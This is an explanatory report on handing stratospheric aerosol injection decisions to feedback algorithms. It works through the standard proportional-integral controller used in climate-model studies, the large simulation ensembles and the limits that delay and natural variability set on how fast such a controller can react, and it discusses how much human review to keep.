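# Delegating solar geoengineering control decisions to optimizing algorithms

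## Stratospheric aerosol injection and the decisions an algorithm would make

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposed way of cooling the Earth. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide, or another source of fine reflective particles, at a height of about 20 kilometres, and the resulting haze would reflect a small share of incoming sunlight back to space. SAI is the most studied form of solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the climate, often called solar radiation modification or management (SRM). Nobody has tried SAI on a scale that would change the climate. Researchers have learned about it mostly from volcanoes and from climate models, physics-based computer simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land.

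A stratospheric aerosol injection programme would require decisions every year about how much to inject and where. In many model studies, an algorithm makes these decisions, using the simulated temperatures at the end of each simulated year to set the injection for the next. Newer studies use machine learning for some of this work. Whether an algorithm should control injection into the real atmosphere is a separate question.

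### From gas to haze

In the stratosphere, sulfur dioxide oxidises to sulfuric acid, which condenses into tiny droplets. Near the ground, rain washes particles like these out of the air within weeks, but it does not rain in the stratosphere, so the droplets stay until they sink or the circulation carries them down. Estimates of how long this takes range from one to two years in *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti et al., 2019) to several years in *The Engineering of Climate Engineering* (MacMartin and Kravitz, 2019). Researchers track the haze by its aerosol optical depth (AOD), a measure of how much light it blocks. In the climate model that MacMartin and Kravitz discuss, AOD takes about a year to go most of the way to its new level after the injection rate changes.

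The slow stratospheric circulation moves air from the tropics towards the poles. Material released in one hemisphere therefore mostly stays there and spreads over much of it, so no country could cool only itself this way.

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and over the following year the Earth's surface was roughly half a degree Celsius cooler than it would otherwise have been. Most of the effect had gone after two or three years. To maintain that cooling, a programme would have to keep injecting millions of tonnes a year. If it stopped abruptly, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which is known as termination shock.

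Pinatubo is an imperfect guide, though, because a volcano delivers its sulfur all at once. Under continual injection, new gas condenses onto existing droplets, and droplets collide and merge. Larger droplets scatter less sunlight per unit mass and fall out sooner. Each extra million tonnes therefore tends to produce less cooling than the last, and MacMartin and Kravitz expect that, before deployment, nobody will be able to fully check how well models capture these effects.

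Reflecting one more percent of sunlight would, by their figures, more than cancel the radiative forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre) from all the carbon dioxide people have emitted. The cooling could begin within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of climate intervention. But *Planetary Power* also stresses that the cooling would be uneven and would alter the water cycle. In some regions, the models disagree on whether rainfall would rise or fall. The aerosols would also heat the stratosphere and affect ozone, and they would do almost nothing about ocean acidification.

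### The choices that keep coming back

Public argument about SAI is mostly about whether to start. MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues (2019), in *Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance*, object that this treats as one yes-or-no question what would really be a long series of decisions. The recurring ones are these:

- How much sulfur dioxide to release. This mainly sets the global mean cooling.
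- At which latitudes. Injection in one hemisphere cools that hemisphere more and pushes the tropical rain belt towards the other. Injection at the equator favours the tropics over the poles, and injection farther out does more for high latitudes. That makes at least three independent handles: the overall amount, north against south, and high latitudes against low.
- At what altitude. Particles released higher up generally last longer, but fewer aircraft can get there.
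- In which season. The stratospheric winds and the sunlight at any given latitude both change through the year, so a plan that ignores the season is unlikely to be the best one.
- When to revise any of this, and on what evidence.

The choice of material also matters (alternatives to sulfate include calcite and titanium dioxide), but a programme would presumably make that choice rarely.

How quickly operators should revise their decisions depends on what has happened. After a large eruption, MacMartin and colleagues argue, operators should cut injection within weeks, since the volcano's aerosols already provide some of the cooling. If the eruption was in one hemisphere, they might also want to inject more in the other, to keep the rain belt from shifting and bringing drought to places like the Sahel. Ordinary corrections to hold a temperature steady would come about once a year. Determining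 whether the programme had changed a particular region's rainfall would take much longer. In one simulation they examine, with deployment starting in 2020, the change in South Asia's annual rainfall still did not stand out from natural fluctuations by 2100.

They divide these decisions into strategic ones (whether to deploy, what climate to aim for), which they regard as mainly political, and operational ones (how to adjust the injection), which they regard as mainly technical. They concede that the line between the two cannot be strict. For example, moving some of the injected material from 15°N to 15°S looks like a technical adjustment but may also shift rainfall.

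### Why engineers see a control problem

In engineering, a controller is an algorithm that uses observations of a system to choose its next settings, usually to hold some quantity at a target value, as cruise control does with a car's speed. MacMartin and Kravitz describe SAI as an exceptionally hard control problem because it requires real-time decisions about a system that is nonlinear and poorly understood, and that responds on every timescale from weeks to centuries. There are few observations of the deep ocean, which shapes the response over decades. The climate also fluctuates on its own (internal variability, of which El Niño is the best-known example), and in any one region these fluctuations can easily hide the effect of the aerosols.

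People care about more climate outcomes than a controller has settings to adjust. A controller might hold as many climate variables at their targets as it has independent inputs, but it can't also control the rest. In 2019, MacMartin and Kravitz wrote that at least 3 variables can be controlled and were fairly confident that fewer than 100 can. In the simulations they review, a controller held steady the global mean temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles, but regional temperatures and the balance of rainfall and evaporation still changed. This matters for delegation because somebody has to write an objective, the full statement of what the algorithm is to achieve, and any objective will leave out some outcomes people care about.

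There can also be no full-scale trial before deployment. Small outdoor experiments could test the chemistry and the growth of the droplets. But according to MacMartin and colleagues, an experiment to measure how regional temperature and rainfall respond would have to be so large and last so long that it would be practically equivalent to deployment. Unlike aircraft control software, which goes through test flights before it carries passengers, a climate controller would get its first real test while affecting everyone.

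The two basic ways of choosing the next injection are feedforward and feedback, and most designs combine them. Feedforward is the amount a model predicts will be needed, for example from the expected rise in greenhouse gases. Feedback is a correction based on how far the climate has ended up from its target. MacMartin and colleagues compare feedback to adjusting an unfamiliar shower, which only requires knowing which way to turn the tap, not how the plumbing works.

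Two further tools come from statistics and machine learning. An emulator is a fast approximation of a climate model, fitted to the model's output. It is useful because full models take too much computing time to run many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning trains an algorithm by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. For SAI, the trials have to take place in a climate model or an emulator because the real climate cannot be reset for another attempt.

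### How much to hand over

A committee that met every year and adjusted the injection in response to measured temperatures would be running a feedback loop. MacMartin and Kravitz note that a formal algorithm and a social process both count as feedback if observations lead to adjustments. Delegation to an algorithm is therefore a matter of degree, and three degrees are worth distinguishing. Suppose a large volcano erupts in the northern tropics fifteen years into a programme.

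If the algorithm only advises, it estimates the new sulfur load and recommends a change, such as halving the northern injection for a year. A group of scientists considers this alongside two other forecasts and writes its own flight orders, which may be completely different from the recommendation.

If the algorithm proposes and people approve, the algorithm produces the complete injection schedule, in tonnes for each latitude and month. A panel can reject the schedule but does not draft it, and no aircraft's load changes until the panel signs.

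If the algorithm acts automatically, its new schedule reaches the air bases overnight, and the people in charge find out from the log. They can still halt the system, but the schedule stands unless they do.

Requiring a panel's approval could differ less from automatic action in practice than on paper. A panel that cannot independently check the schedule, and has already given fourteen approvals without incident, may well sign without scrutiny.

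MacMartin and colleagues draw no such scale, and they discuss delegating to human experts. They argue that political bodies are too slow and lack the technical knowledge to make operational adjustments, and that delay leads to larger departures from the goal. Governments might therefore agree on the rules for adjustment in advance and empower specialists to apply them. One precedent they offer is electricity grids, which computerised systems and trained staff run on timescales shorter than a minute, under public regulators. The other is central banking, where bankers have wide latitude to set interest rates within limits that politicians have fixed.

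The comparison with grids supports only limited automation. Grids need computer control because no person can react within seconds, whereas the most urgent SAI decision on the list allows weeks and the routine one comes once a year. That timing is a reason to have rules ready, and perhaps to keep legislatures out of the yearly adjustment, but it leaves ample time for a person to approve each decision. A case for fully automatic control would have to rest on something else, such as the complexity of the calculation or a wish to shield it from political pressure. Grid operators have also had decades of daily practice, including with faults, which an aerosol programme would lack at the start.

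### Where the idea came from

Scientists were suggesting stratospheric aerosols as a remedy for warming in the 1970s, but for a long time modellers mostly studied the effects of injecting a given amount at a given place, or just reduced the sunlight in the model. They began treating injection as a design problem around 2010, when George Ban-Weiss and Ken Caldeira asked which distribution of aerosol over latitude would best offset the effects of carbon dioxide.

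Feedback was introduced as a convenience for modellers. The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project has different climate models run the same experiments, and in some of these the modeller must balance the forcing from extra carbon dioxide by reducing sunlight. The guidelines suggested finding the right reduction by trial and error. Jarvis and Leedal (2012), in *The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)*, proposed using a controller instead. They used model predictive control, in which an algorithm plans several steps ahead with a simple model, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. They argued mainly that this would save repeated runs and make experiments more comparable. They also called the controller an interesting analogue for a real deployment, in which a "policy agent" would act while unsure how well the technology works.

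Within two years, other researchers had used feedback to hold global temperature steady in one climate model. They then tried the same algorithm in a second model without retuning it, which roughly imitated the move from a model to the real planet. By 2017, a controller was adjusting sulfur dioxide injection at four latitudes in a detailed simulation. MacMartin and Kravitz reviewed this work for control engineers and called the task "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered".

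Rolnick and colleagues quoted that phrase in their survey of what machine learning could do about climate change, in a short passage headed "Engineering a planetary control system". They suggested using neural networks and Bayesian methods to learn quickly how the climate responds, and reinforcement learning to decide where and when to release aerosols, and cited one early attempt that used a neural-network emulator. They marked the topic as high leverage, long-term and of uncertain impact, and declined to evaluate or recommend any geoengineering technique.

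All of these controllers have run only in simulation. The papers mostly present them as research tools, and MacMartin and Kravitz say explicitly that the work is for now meant to inform a later decision about whether to deploy at all. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) comes closer to describing a working system, with aircraft as the actuators and satellites measuring temperature and AOD. A fast inner loop would choose the injections at four locations, and a slower outer loop would compute the temperature pattern for the inner loop to aim at. The algorithm would therefore make some of the decisions that MacMartin and colleagues reserve for politics, although people would still write the constraints. The system remains a sketch, since the paper's one numerical test uses a three-variable model of carbon, economic output and renewable energy, without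 aerosols.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no concrete public proposal to put an algorithm in charge of a real SAI programme, though a little-reported one could exist. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out the research needed before anyone could decide on responsible use. It starts with desk studies, moves to small outdoor experiments and finally reaches monitored cooling. Its overview lists emulators of surface climate among the tasks but mentions no automatic controller.

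The closest example in the news is a satellite proposal. In late August 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that the planet would need "sentient satellites" to control its temperature, a plan that climate scientists have not endorsed (Ecarma, 2026, *Musk’s wild new plan to save the world*). He had proposed a similar constellation in November 2025. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *马斯克提出新计划* (2026), the satellites would sit between the Earth and the Sun, and the AI on board would continually make small changes to their orbits and positions without waiting for human commands. On the scale above, at least the steering would be automatic action. The report doesn't give a target temperature or indicate who would choose one.

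## How the standard feedback controller sets injection rates

Most simulations in which an algorithm sets the injection rates use the same controller or a close variant of it. *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) published the controller with all its equations and constants. The study ran it in CESM1(WACCM), a US climate model that simulates the ocean, land and ice together with stratospheric chemistry and the growth of the aerosol droplets. The controller uses no machine learning. Once every simulated year, it takes three numbers that summarise the Earth's surface temperature and calculates four injection rates, using arithmetic that a person could do with a calculator in a few minutes.

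### The three controlled temperatures

Each of the three numbers is an average of T(ψ), the annual mean surface temperature at latitude ψ, over the Earth's surface area A. They differ only in how much weight each latitude gets:

- T0 = (1/A) ∫ T(ψ) dA, the global mean temperature
- T1 = (1/A) ∫ T(ψ) sin ψ dA, the north-south difference
- T2 = (1/A) ∫ T(ψ) ½(3 sin²ψ − 1) dA, the equator-to-pole difference

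The weight in T1 runs from −1 at the South Pole to +1 at the North Pole, so T1 rises when the north warms more than the south. The weight in T2 is −½ at the equator and +1 at both poles, so T2 is negative when the poles are colder than the tropics and rises when the poles warm faster.

Kravitz and colleagues wanted to hold all three at their 2020 values. They set the targets by averaging a run without injection over 2015–2024, which gave 288.13 K for T0 (about 15°C), 0.76 K for T1 and −5.98 K for T2. Because of the weighting, T1 and T2 are smaller than the temperature differences they represent. If temperature followed these patterns exactly, a T1 of 0.76 K would mean the Northern Hemisphere was about 2.3 K warmer than the Southern on average, and a T2 of −5.98 K would mean the poles were about 45 K colder than the equator.

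Extra carbon dioxide raises all three numbers. In earlier simulations, dimming the sun or injecting near the equator could bring T0 back down but left the poles too warm and tended to cool the north more than the south, which can move the tropical rains. Controlling T1 and T2 as well was meant to avoid these side effects. Kravitz and colleagues wrote that they were "not qualified" to choose which climate objectives matter most.

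### From sulfur to haze to temperature

The four injection sites are at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N, about 5 kilometres above the top of the lower atmosphere. *Holistic Assessment of SO2 Injections Using CESM1(WACCM)* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial runs that led to this choice. There were 42 ten-year simulations, with different amounts of sulfur dioxide injected at latitudes from 50°S to 50°N and at two heights, followed by a few runs that combined sites.

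The controller does not go directly from temperatures to tonnes. It first works out what the haze should look like, as an AOD at each latitude built from three patterns:

AOD(ψ) = ℓ0 + ℓ1 sin ψ + ℓ2 ½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

Here ℓ0 is the uniform part of the haze. A positive ℓ1 means more haze in the north and a negative ℓ1 means more in the south, while ℓ2 thickens the haze towards both poles. Winds carry the aerosols, so no programme could produce these shapes exactly, but combining injections at the four sites comes reasonably close. Injecting at 15°S and 15°N together mostly changes ℓ0. Injecting at 15° and 30° in one hemisphere puts more haze in that hemisphere than in the other, and injecting at 30°S and 30°N together adds haze towards the poles.

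Kravitz and colleagues also used the trial runs to estimate how much each pattern changes each temperature. They call this table of sensitivities the influence matrix. The values here are in kelvin per unit of optical depth. The trial runs gave separate estimates for northward and southward tilts for ℓ1, and the column shows the one they used in their calculation.

| | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
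| T0 | −5.26 | −0.49 | −0.13 |
| T1 | −1.23 | −1.52 | −0.04 |
| T2 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.28 |

A uniform haze lowers all three temperatures. It lowers T1 because it cools the north more than the south. But the entries above the diagonal are fairly small, so the controller can choose ℓ0 to correct the global mean, then ℓ1 to correct the remaining north-south difference, and finally ℓ2 for the poles.

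### The prediction and the correction

The feedforward is the haze that the influence matrix predicts will be needed. The run used RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions in which T0 rises by about 0.0595 K a year. Dividing this by 5.26 gives about 0.011, the yearly increase in ℓ0 that should cancel the warming.

Greenhouse gases raise T1 by 0.0056 K a year, but the yearly increase in uniform haze lowers it by 0.0135 K. The haze therefore has to tilt south, even though greenhouse gases alone would require more haze in the north, so ℓ1 changes by −0.005 a year. The same reasoning gives an increase in ℓ2 of about 0.010 a year.

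Aircraft can't remove sulfur, so the controller has to avoid combinations of the three patterns that would require a negative injection somewhere. It requires ℓ0 to be at least as large as both |ℓ1| and |ℓ1| + ℓ2. When a combination violates either condition, the controller shrinks ℓ1 or ℓ2 and leaves ℓ0 unchanged. In the feedforward, this reduces the yearly increase in ℓ2 from 0.010 to 0.006.

These conditions set an order of priority, which Henry, Haywood and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 simulations*: first the global mean, then the difference between the hemispheres, then the difference between equator and poles. If injections at the four sites cannot meet all three targets, the controller gives up the equator-to-pole target first. This apparently technical safeguard therefore includes a choice, if a small one, about whose climate matters.

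The feedback is a correction to the prediction. For each temperature, let e be last year's departure from the target, in kelvin, and E the sum of all the yearly departures since the start, in kelvin-years. The corrections are:

- Δℓ0 = 0.028 e0 + 0.028 E0
- Δℓ1 = −0.75 Δℓ0 + 0.13 e1 + 0.13 E1
- Δℓ2 = −Δℓ0 − Δℓ1 + 0.39 e2 + 0.39 E2

Engineers call this proportional-integral control. The proportional term responds to e, the error in the year that has just ended, while the integral term responds to E, the error accumulated over the whole record. A controller with only the proportional term would never quite reach its target if the prediction were too low, because the correction would disappear along with the error. The integral term grows for as long as the planet is too warm and holds its value once the error is gone.

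The constants 0.028, 0.13 and 0.39 are the gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts. The gain for T2 is the largest because ℓ2 has little effect on T2. The terms without an e or E compensate for side effects. For example, extra uniform haze would cool the north too much, so the controller also shifts the haze south.

Kravitz and colleagues took the gains from their earlier work on dimming the sun instead of tuning them in the full model. Dimming sunlight by 1% changes the Earth's energy balance by about −2.4 watts per square metre, and adding one unit of optical depth changes it by about −23, roughly ten times as much, so they divided the old gains by ten. The resulting controller has a response time of about five years. Higher gains would shorten the response time but make the system less stable.

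### One yearly update, worked through

Suppose the controller is setting the injection for the tenth year after 2020. Last year the planet was 0.2 K too warm, and the yearly errors so far, including that one, add up to 0.5 K-years. T1 and T2 are on target and have no accumulated error.

The feedforward is ten times the yearly increments: 0.11 for ℓ0, −0.05 for ℓ1 and 0.06 for ℓ2. The feedback corrections are:

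- Δℓ0 = 0.028 × 0.2 + 0.028 × 0.5 = 0.0196
- Δℓ1 = −0.75 × 0.0196 = −0.0147
- Δℓ2 = −0.0196 + 0.0147 = −0.0049

Adding the two gives ℓ0 = 0.1296, ℓ1 = −0.0647 and ℓ2 = 0.0551. Both conditions hold, since 0.1296 is larger than both 0.0647 and 0.0647 + 0.0551 = 0.1198.

The last step converts haze into millions of tonnes (teragrams, Tg) of sulfur dioxide a year. Because ℓ1 is negative here, write S for its size, 0.0647. The published conversion then becomes:

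- 30°S: 20 S + 40 ℓ2 = 3.5
- 15°S: 30 (ℓ0 − S − ℓ2) + 45 S = 3.2
- 15°N: 30 (ℓ0 − S − ℓ2) = 0.3
- 30°N: 40 ℓ2 = 2.2

The total is 9.2 Tg. To see what the feedback contributed, compare this with the injection that the feedforward alone would have produced:

| Site | Feedforward only (Tg a year) | With feedback (Tg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 30°S | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 15°S | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 15°N | 0.0 | 0.3 |
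| 30°N | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Total | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The planet as a whole was slightly too warm, so the controller sends most of the extra sulfur to 15°S and slightly reduces the amount injected at 30°N. It concentrates the correction in the south because T1 was on target and, according to the influence matrix, more haze everywhere would have moved it off target.

By the same matrix, the whole correction produces about 0.1 K of cooling, half of last year's error. If the next year were exactly on target, the proportional term would be zero, but the integral term would still add 0.014 to ℓ0, and the feedforward term would rise by another year's increment.

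The controller makes this correction whatever the cause of the warm year. The prediction might have been too low, or the model's own El Niño might have raised the temperature for a few months. (*Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control* uses an offline copy of a later version of the controller to study how natural fluctuations alter the injection.)

### The simulation from 2020 to 2099

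Without injection, the model warmed by nearly 5 K over the 80 years. With the controller running, the typical yearly deviation from target (the root-mean-square error) was 0.19 K for T0, 0.06 K for T1 and 0.04 K for T2. Kravitz and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that aerosol injection could meet several climate targets at once in a model of this complexity.

In the last year, the controller injected 51 Tg of sulfur dioxide, mostly at 30°N and 30°S. That is three to five times as much as Pinatubo released, depending on the estimate for Pinatubo. The global mean optical depth reached 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 in a simulation of the Pinatubo eruption with a similar model.

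The feedforward was rather poor. When Kravitz and colleagues fitted a new one to the finished run, the yearly increase in ℓ0 was 0.0079 instead of 0.011, and the southward tilt almost disappeared. They attribute the error to the ten-year trial runs, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much. Injection in the south therefore seemed less effective than it was, and the prediction included a large and growing amount at 15°S. The controller injected about as much in the south as predicted for the first couple of decades, then far less, with very little at 15°S. I think the most persuasive part of the study is that the controller met its targets even though the prediction was wrong by about 40% for the main variable.

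The prediction also came from a finished run of the same model under the same emissions, so the controller started with the future rate of warming built in. Kravitz and colleagues point out that no real programme would have this advantage, and suggest that a real system would need to revise its prediction every year as expectations about emissions changed.

The controller met its three annual targets but did not control seasonal temperatures, sea ice or rainfall. At high latitudes, aerosols cool only when there is sunlight to reflect, whereas greenhouse gases warm all year and most strongly in winter. The controller therefore had to cool the summers too much to get the annual average right, and the winters stayed too warm. September Arctic sea ice, which vanished by about 2050 without injection, grew beyond its 2020 extent with injection. The water cycle also weakened, with global rainfall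 falling below its 2020 level but staying above the preindustrial level.

None of the remaining changes in temperature or rainfall were statistically significant in the maps of the final two decades. But this was a single run, which gives little statistical power to tell a regional side effect from natural fluctuations.

The last of the four steps in their own recipe for designing a strategy is to check it in a model other than the one used to build it. They skipped this step because very few models at the time simulated the necessary aerosol processes, and they acknowledge that this limits what the run can show about robustness.

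### Larger ensembles and simpler versions

Later projects kept the basic method and changed the scenario, the targets or the number of sites.

| Experiment | Emissions and start | Held at target | Sites | Injection near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Very high, 2020 | T0, T1, T2 | Four | 51 Tg a year, mostly 30°N and 30°S |
| GLENS | Very high, 2020 | T0, T1, T2 | Four | 52 Tg a year, mostly 30°N and 30°S |
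| ARISE-SAI-1.5 | Moderate, 2035 | T0, T1, T2 | Four | Roughly 10 Tg a year, mostly 15°S |
| G6-1.5K-SAI | Moderate, 2035 | T0 only | Two, equal amounts | 12.5 Tg a year on average |

The Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS) avoided relying on a single run. In *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project*, Tilmes, Richter and colleagues (2018) ran the controller separately in 20 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Natural fluctuations made the simulations diverge, so the controller set slightly different injections in each.

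In any one year, the ensemble's runs without injection differed from each other by about 0.11 K in T0, 0.05 K in T1 and 0.04 K in T2. The original errors in T1 and T2 were therefore close to the model's natural noise, and a controller that acts once a year could hardly have made them smaller.

In GLENS, the controller kept T0 on target, but T1 stayed slightly too high after 2040. Tilmes and colleagues explain that the feedback "never quite caught up" with the growing greenhouse effect. A proportional-integral controller should behave this way when its prediction falls short by more each year, because the correction has to keep growing and the integral term grows only while there is an error. T2 also drifted, and by the end of the century its change was about 15% of what would have occurred without injection. Tilmes and colleagues also stress that the scenario was not meant as a realistic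 application, and that its high emissions were meant to make side effects and limits easier to see.

*Reaching 1.5 and 2.0 °C global surface temperature targets* (Tilmes, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) used the same four sites and three targets in CESM2, the next version of the model. Its main scenario was an overshoot, in which injection only has to offset a temporary peak in warming.

The later ARISE-SAI simulations were designed to represent a more plausible deployment. In *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022) used moderate emissions, started injection in 2035 and held the global mean temperature near 1.5°C above preindustrial. They also lowered the injection height to about 21.5 kilometres, which they expect aircraft adapted from existing technology to reach. The average of ten CESM2 runs stayed very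 close to all three targets. Temperatures over most of the globe stayed within 0.5 K of the reference period, although part of the North Atlantic remained too cool and global rainfall fell.

In CESM2, the controller put most of the sulfur at 15°S, where GLENS had used almost none, and next to nothing at 30°N. The goals were the same as in GLENS, but CESM2 responds differently to greenhouse gases, and the emissions were different. The concentration in the Southern Hemisphere followed from the targets and the way this one model warms, without anyone choosing it. When Henry and colleagues ran the same strategy in a British model, UKESM1, most of the sulfur went to the Northern Hemisphere instead, and the controller missed its T2 target, leaving the Arctic too warm.

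For the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project's G6-1.5K-SAI experiment, Visioni, Robock and colleagues (2024) dropped the four-site controller because few models could run it. Only T0 has a target, and the sulfur is split equally between 30°N and 30°S. They cite CESM2 results in which this simpler strategy kept most of the benefits of the four-site one.

Four models have now run G6-1.5K-SAI. Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, report that the models needed between 8.9 and 15.0 million tonnes a year in 2065–2084, mainly because they differ in how much warming there is to offset. The cooling per million tonnes is similar across the models, at about 0.11°C, but Lee and colleagues warn that this may be partly a coincidence, because differences in how much haze a tonne produces largely cancel differences in how much a given haze cools. With T1 and T2 uncontrolled,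 CESM2 overcooled most of the Northern Hemisphere and left most of the Southern too warm. CMIP's *Experiment Setup and Forcings Guidance* keeps the two-site design for the successor experiment, G7-1.5K-SAI.

The method also works, up to a point, for marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low ocean clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *First simulations of feedback algorithm‐regulated marine cloud brightening*, built a controller that each year sets the area of ocean to brighten, instead of an amount of sulfur. It held global warming to 1.5°C in CESM2, but it took longer than intended to settle, and controlling the global mean temperature did nothing by itself to prevent the regional side effects of brightening clouds in the tropics. Their 2024 preprint adds that conditions from earlier years may continue to affect Arctic sea ice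 and Atlantic circulation.

### Automatic control of a simulated planet

In all these experiments the controller acts automatically, which is the highest of the three degrees of delegation. The CESM2 runs in *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024), a study of delayed deployment, follow the usual cycle. The model injects sulfur dioxide at every time step, and at the end of each year the controller calculates the next year's rates. The simulation then continues with those rates without human approval. In GLENS, the controller set about 1,600 yearly schedules across 20 runs of 80 years each.

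People still shaped those schedules by choosing the emissions scenario, the targets, the sites, the gains and the order of priority, and they changed some of these between experiments. But they made these choices only before or after a run. If a run went badly, they could delete it and start again.

The studies automate control for practical reasons. Pausing a run every simulated year so that people could review the schedule would take far too long, and the researchers were testing whether the targets were achievable, not whether the controller should have authority. None of these studies compares automatic control with control that includes human review of the schedule, so they provide no evidence that removing the reviewer improves the result.

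The controller's arithmetic gives little reason to remove a human reviewer, who could recompute a year's schedule from the published equations and trace each tonne injected to a temperature error or a prediction. Judging whether the influence matrix and the targets were right would be harder, but the controller does not check them either.

Lee and colleagues write that the models in G6-1.5K-SAI use a feedback controller "for convenience" and don't strictly need one. Visioni and colleagues report that changing the injection every year rather than every ten years made no functional difference in the earlier G6sulfur experiment. The standard controller would be too slow to respond to a large volcanic eruption because it waits until the end of the year to adjust the injection rate.

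## Why delay and natural variability limit how fast a controller can react

The standard controller takes about five years to correct most of an error, and higher gains would shorten that. *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control* (MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues, 2014) explains why the gains can't be raised very far. Global temperature responds late to any change in forcing, and the controller reacts partly to internal variability that would have passed anyway. A strong correction for one year's El Niño may take effect during the next year's La Niña, the cold phase of the same Pacific cycle, and add to the cooling. Slow decisions make this problem worse, so the analysis is directly relevant to whether people should approve each change.

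### Following a fluctuation around the loop

The analysis uses a very simple climate model, with a thin surface layer above a deep ocean into which heat slowly diffuses. MacMartin and colleagues fitted it to HadCM3L, a British climate model, using runs in which sunlight rose and fell by 1% in regular cycles of different lengths. Those runs showed how much the temperature varied at each cycle length and how far it lagged behind the sunlight.

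With feedback running, the departure from the target temperature is:

Te = G / (1 + GK) × (Fr + w)

- Te is the departure from the target.
- G is the climate's response, meaning how much and how late temperature changes for a given forcing.
- K is the controller's response, meaning how much cooling it orders for a given departure.
- Fr is the leftover forcing, the part of the greenhouse effect that the feedforward failed to cancel.
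- w is a random forcing that stands in for internal variability.

Without feedback, K is zero and the departure is simply G × (Fr + w). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the sensitivity function:

S = 1 / (1 + GK)

S is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a fluctuation. It multiplies both Fr and w, so at any given frequency feedback scales an error in the greenhouse forecast and a natural fluctuation by the same factor.

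The product GK measures the size and timing of the correction relative to the fluctuation that caused it. If the temperature drifts over a century and the correction is four times as large as the drift that remains, with almost no lag, then GK is 4, S is 1/5, and feedback removes 80% of the drift. In a cycle of a few years, the correction might be half as large as the fluctuation and arrive half a cycle late, cooling the planet when it is already cool. GK is then −0.5, S is 2, and feedback doubles the fluctuation. If the late correction were as large as the fluctuation, GK would be −1, the denominator of S would be zero, and the oscillation would sustain itself.

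### The waterbed effect

It would be convenient to have the first of these cases without the second. A theorem from control theory rules that out for any system that cannot respond instantly:

∫ log |S(iω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where feedback damps fluctuations (|S| below 1) and positive where it amplifies them (|S| above 1). Its total over all frequencies is zero, so damping at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere.

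The theorem takes a slightly different form for a controller that acts in discrete steps, such as once a year. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) shows that the constraint in this case depends on whether the system would run away without control. The simple climate model would not, so damping and amplification still balance. But yearly measurements cannot represent cycles shorter than two years, and measurements every two years cannot represent cycles shorter than four, so measuring less often leaves a narrower range of frequencies over which the amplification can be spread.

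As a rough calculation, suppose a controller halves every fluctuation with a period longer than 20 years, which means it must amplify faster ones. With yearly decisions, it could in principle spread the amplification evenly over periods of 2 to 20 years, increasing each fluctuation by about 8%. With decisions every two years, the amplification has to fit into periods of 4 to 20 years and rises to about 19%. Real controllers can't spread it evenly, so they amplify some fluctuations by more than these figures.

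More sophisticated algorithms face the same constraint. MacMartin and colleagues considered controllers that learn the climate's behaviour as they run, and others that plan ahead with a detailed model. These methods can improve the feedforward, leaving less for the feedback to correct, but the remaining feedback still amplifies variability at some timescales.

### The trade-off in years

To put numbers on the trade-off, MacMartin and colleagues tried many combinations of gains in the simple model. They measured response time as the time the controller needs to bring an error down to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial size, and amplification at whichever frequency it was worst. The fastest achievable responses were:

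| Largest amplification allowed | Decisions every year | Decisions every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 6.7 years | 11 years |

In this model, a controller that makes decisions yearly and has a five-year response time has a peak amplification of at least 10%. If it makes decisions every two years, no choice of gains achieves a five-year response time while keeping peak amplification under 20%.

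The two-yearly controller sets its forcing from the average temperature of the past two years and then holds it for the next two. The temperature data are on average a year old when the controller sets the forcing, and at any moment the current setting is on average another year old, so the total delay is about two years. Averaging over a longer period to avoid reacting to El Niño is counterproductive, because the integral term already averages over the whole record and waiting for more data mostly adds delay.

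These limits are probably optimistic for aerosols, because the study adjusted sunlight directly and immediately, whereas the haze responds slowly when the injection rate changes.

The 10% and 20% figures are not safety thresholds. MacMartin and colleagues write that the effect of altered variability on people and ecosystems is unknown. Amplifying the whole 0.11 K yearly spread in GLENS by 20% would add only about 0.02 K. That seems minor on its own, and a badly chosen gain is the larger danger.

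### Oscillation in a full climate model

MacMartin and colleagues compared two sets of controller gains. The "high" gains cut sunlight by 1.2% for each degree of current temperature error and by another 1.8% for each degree-year of accumulated error, and the "low" gains were half as large. In the simple model, high gains with yearly decisions amplified fluctuations by 60% at the worst frequency. With decisions every two years, the temperature overshot the target and oscillated before settling. Once they added natural variability, the controller kept driving fluctuations with a period of six to seven years.

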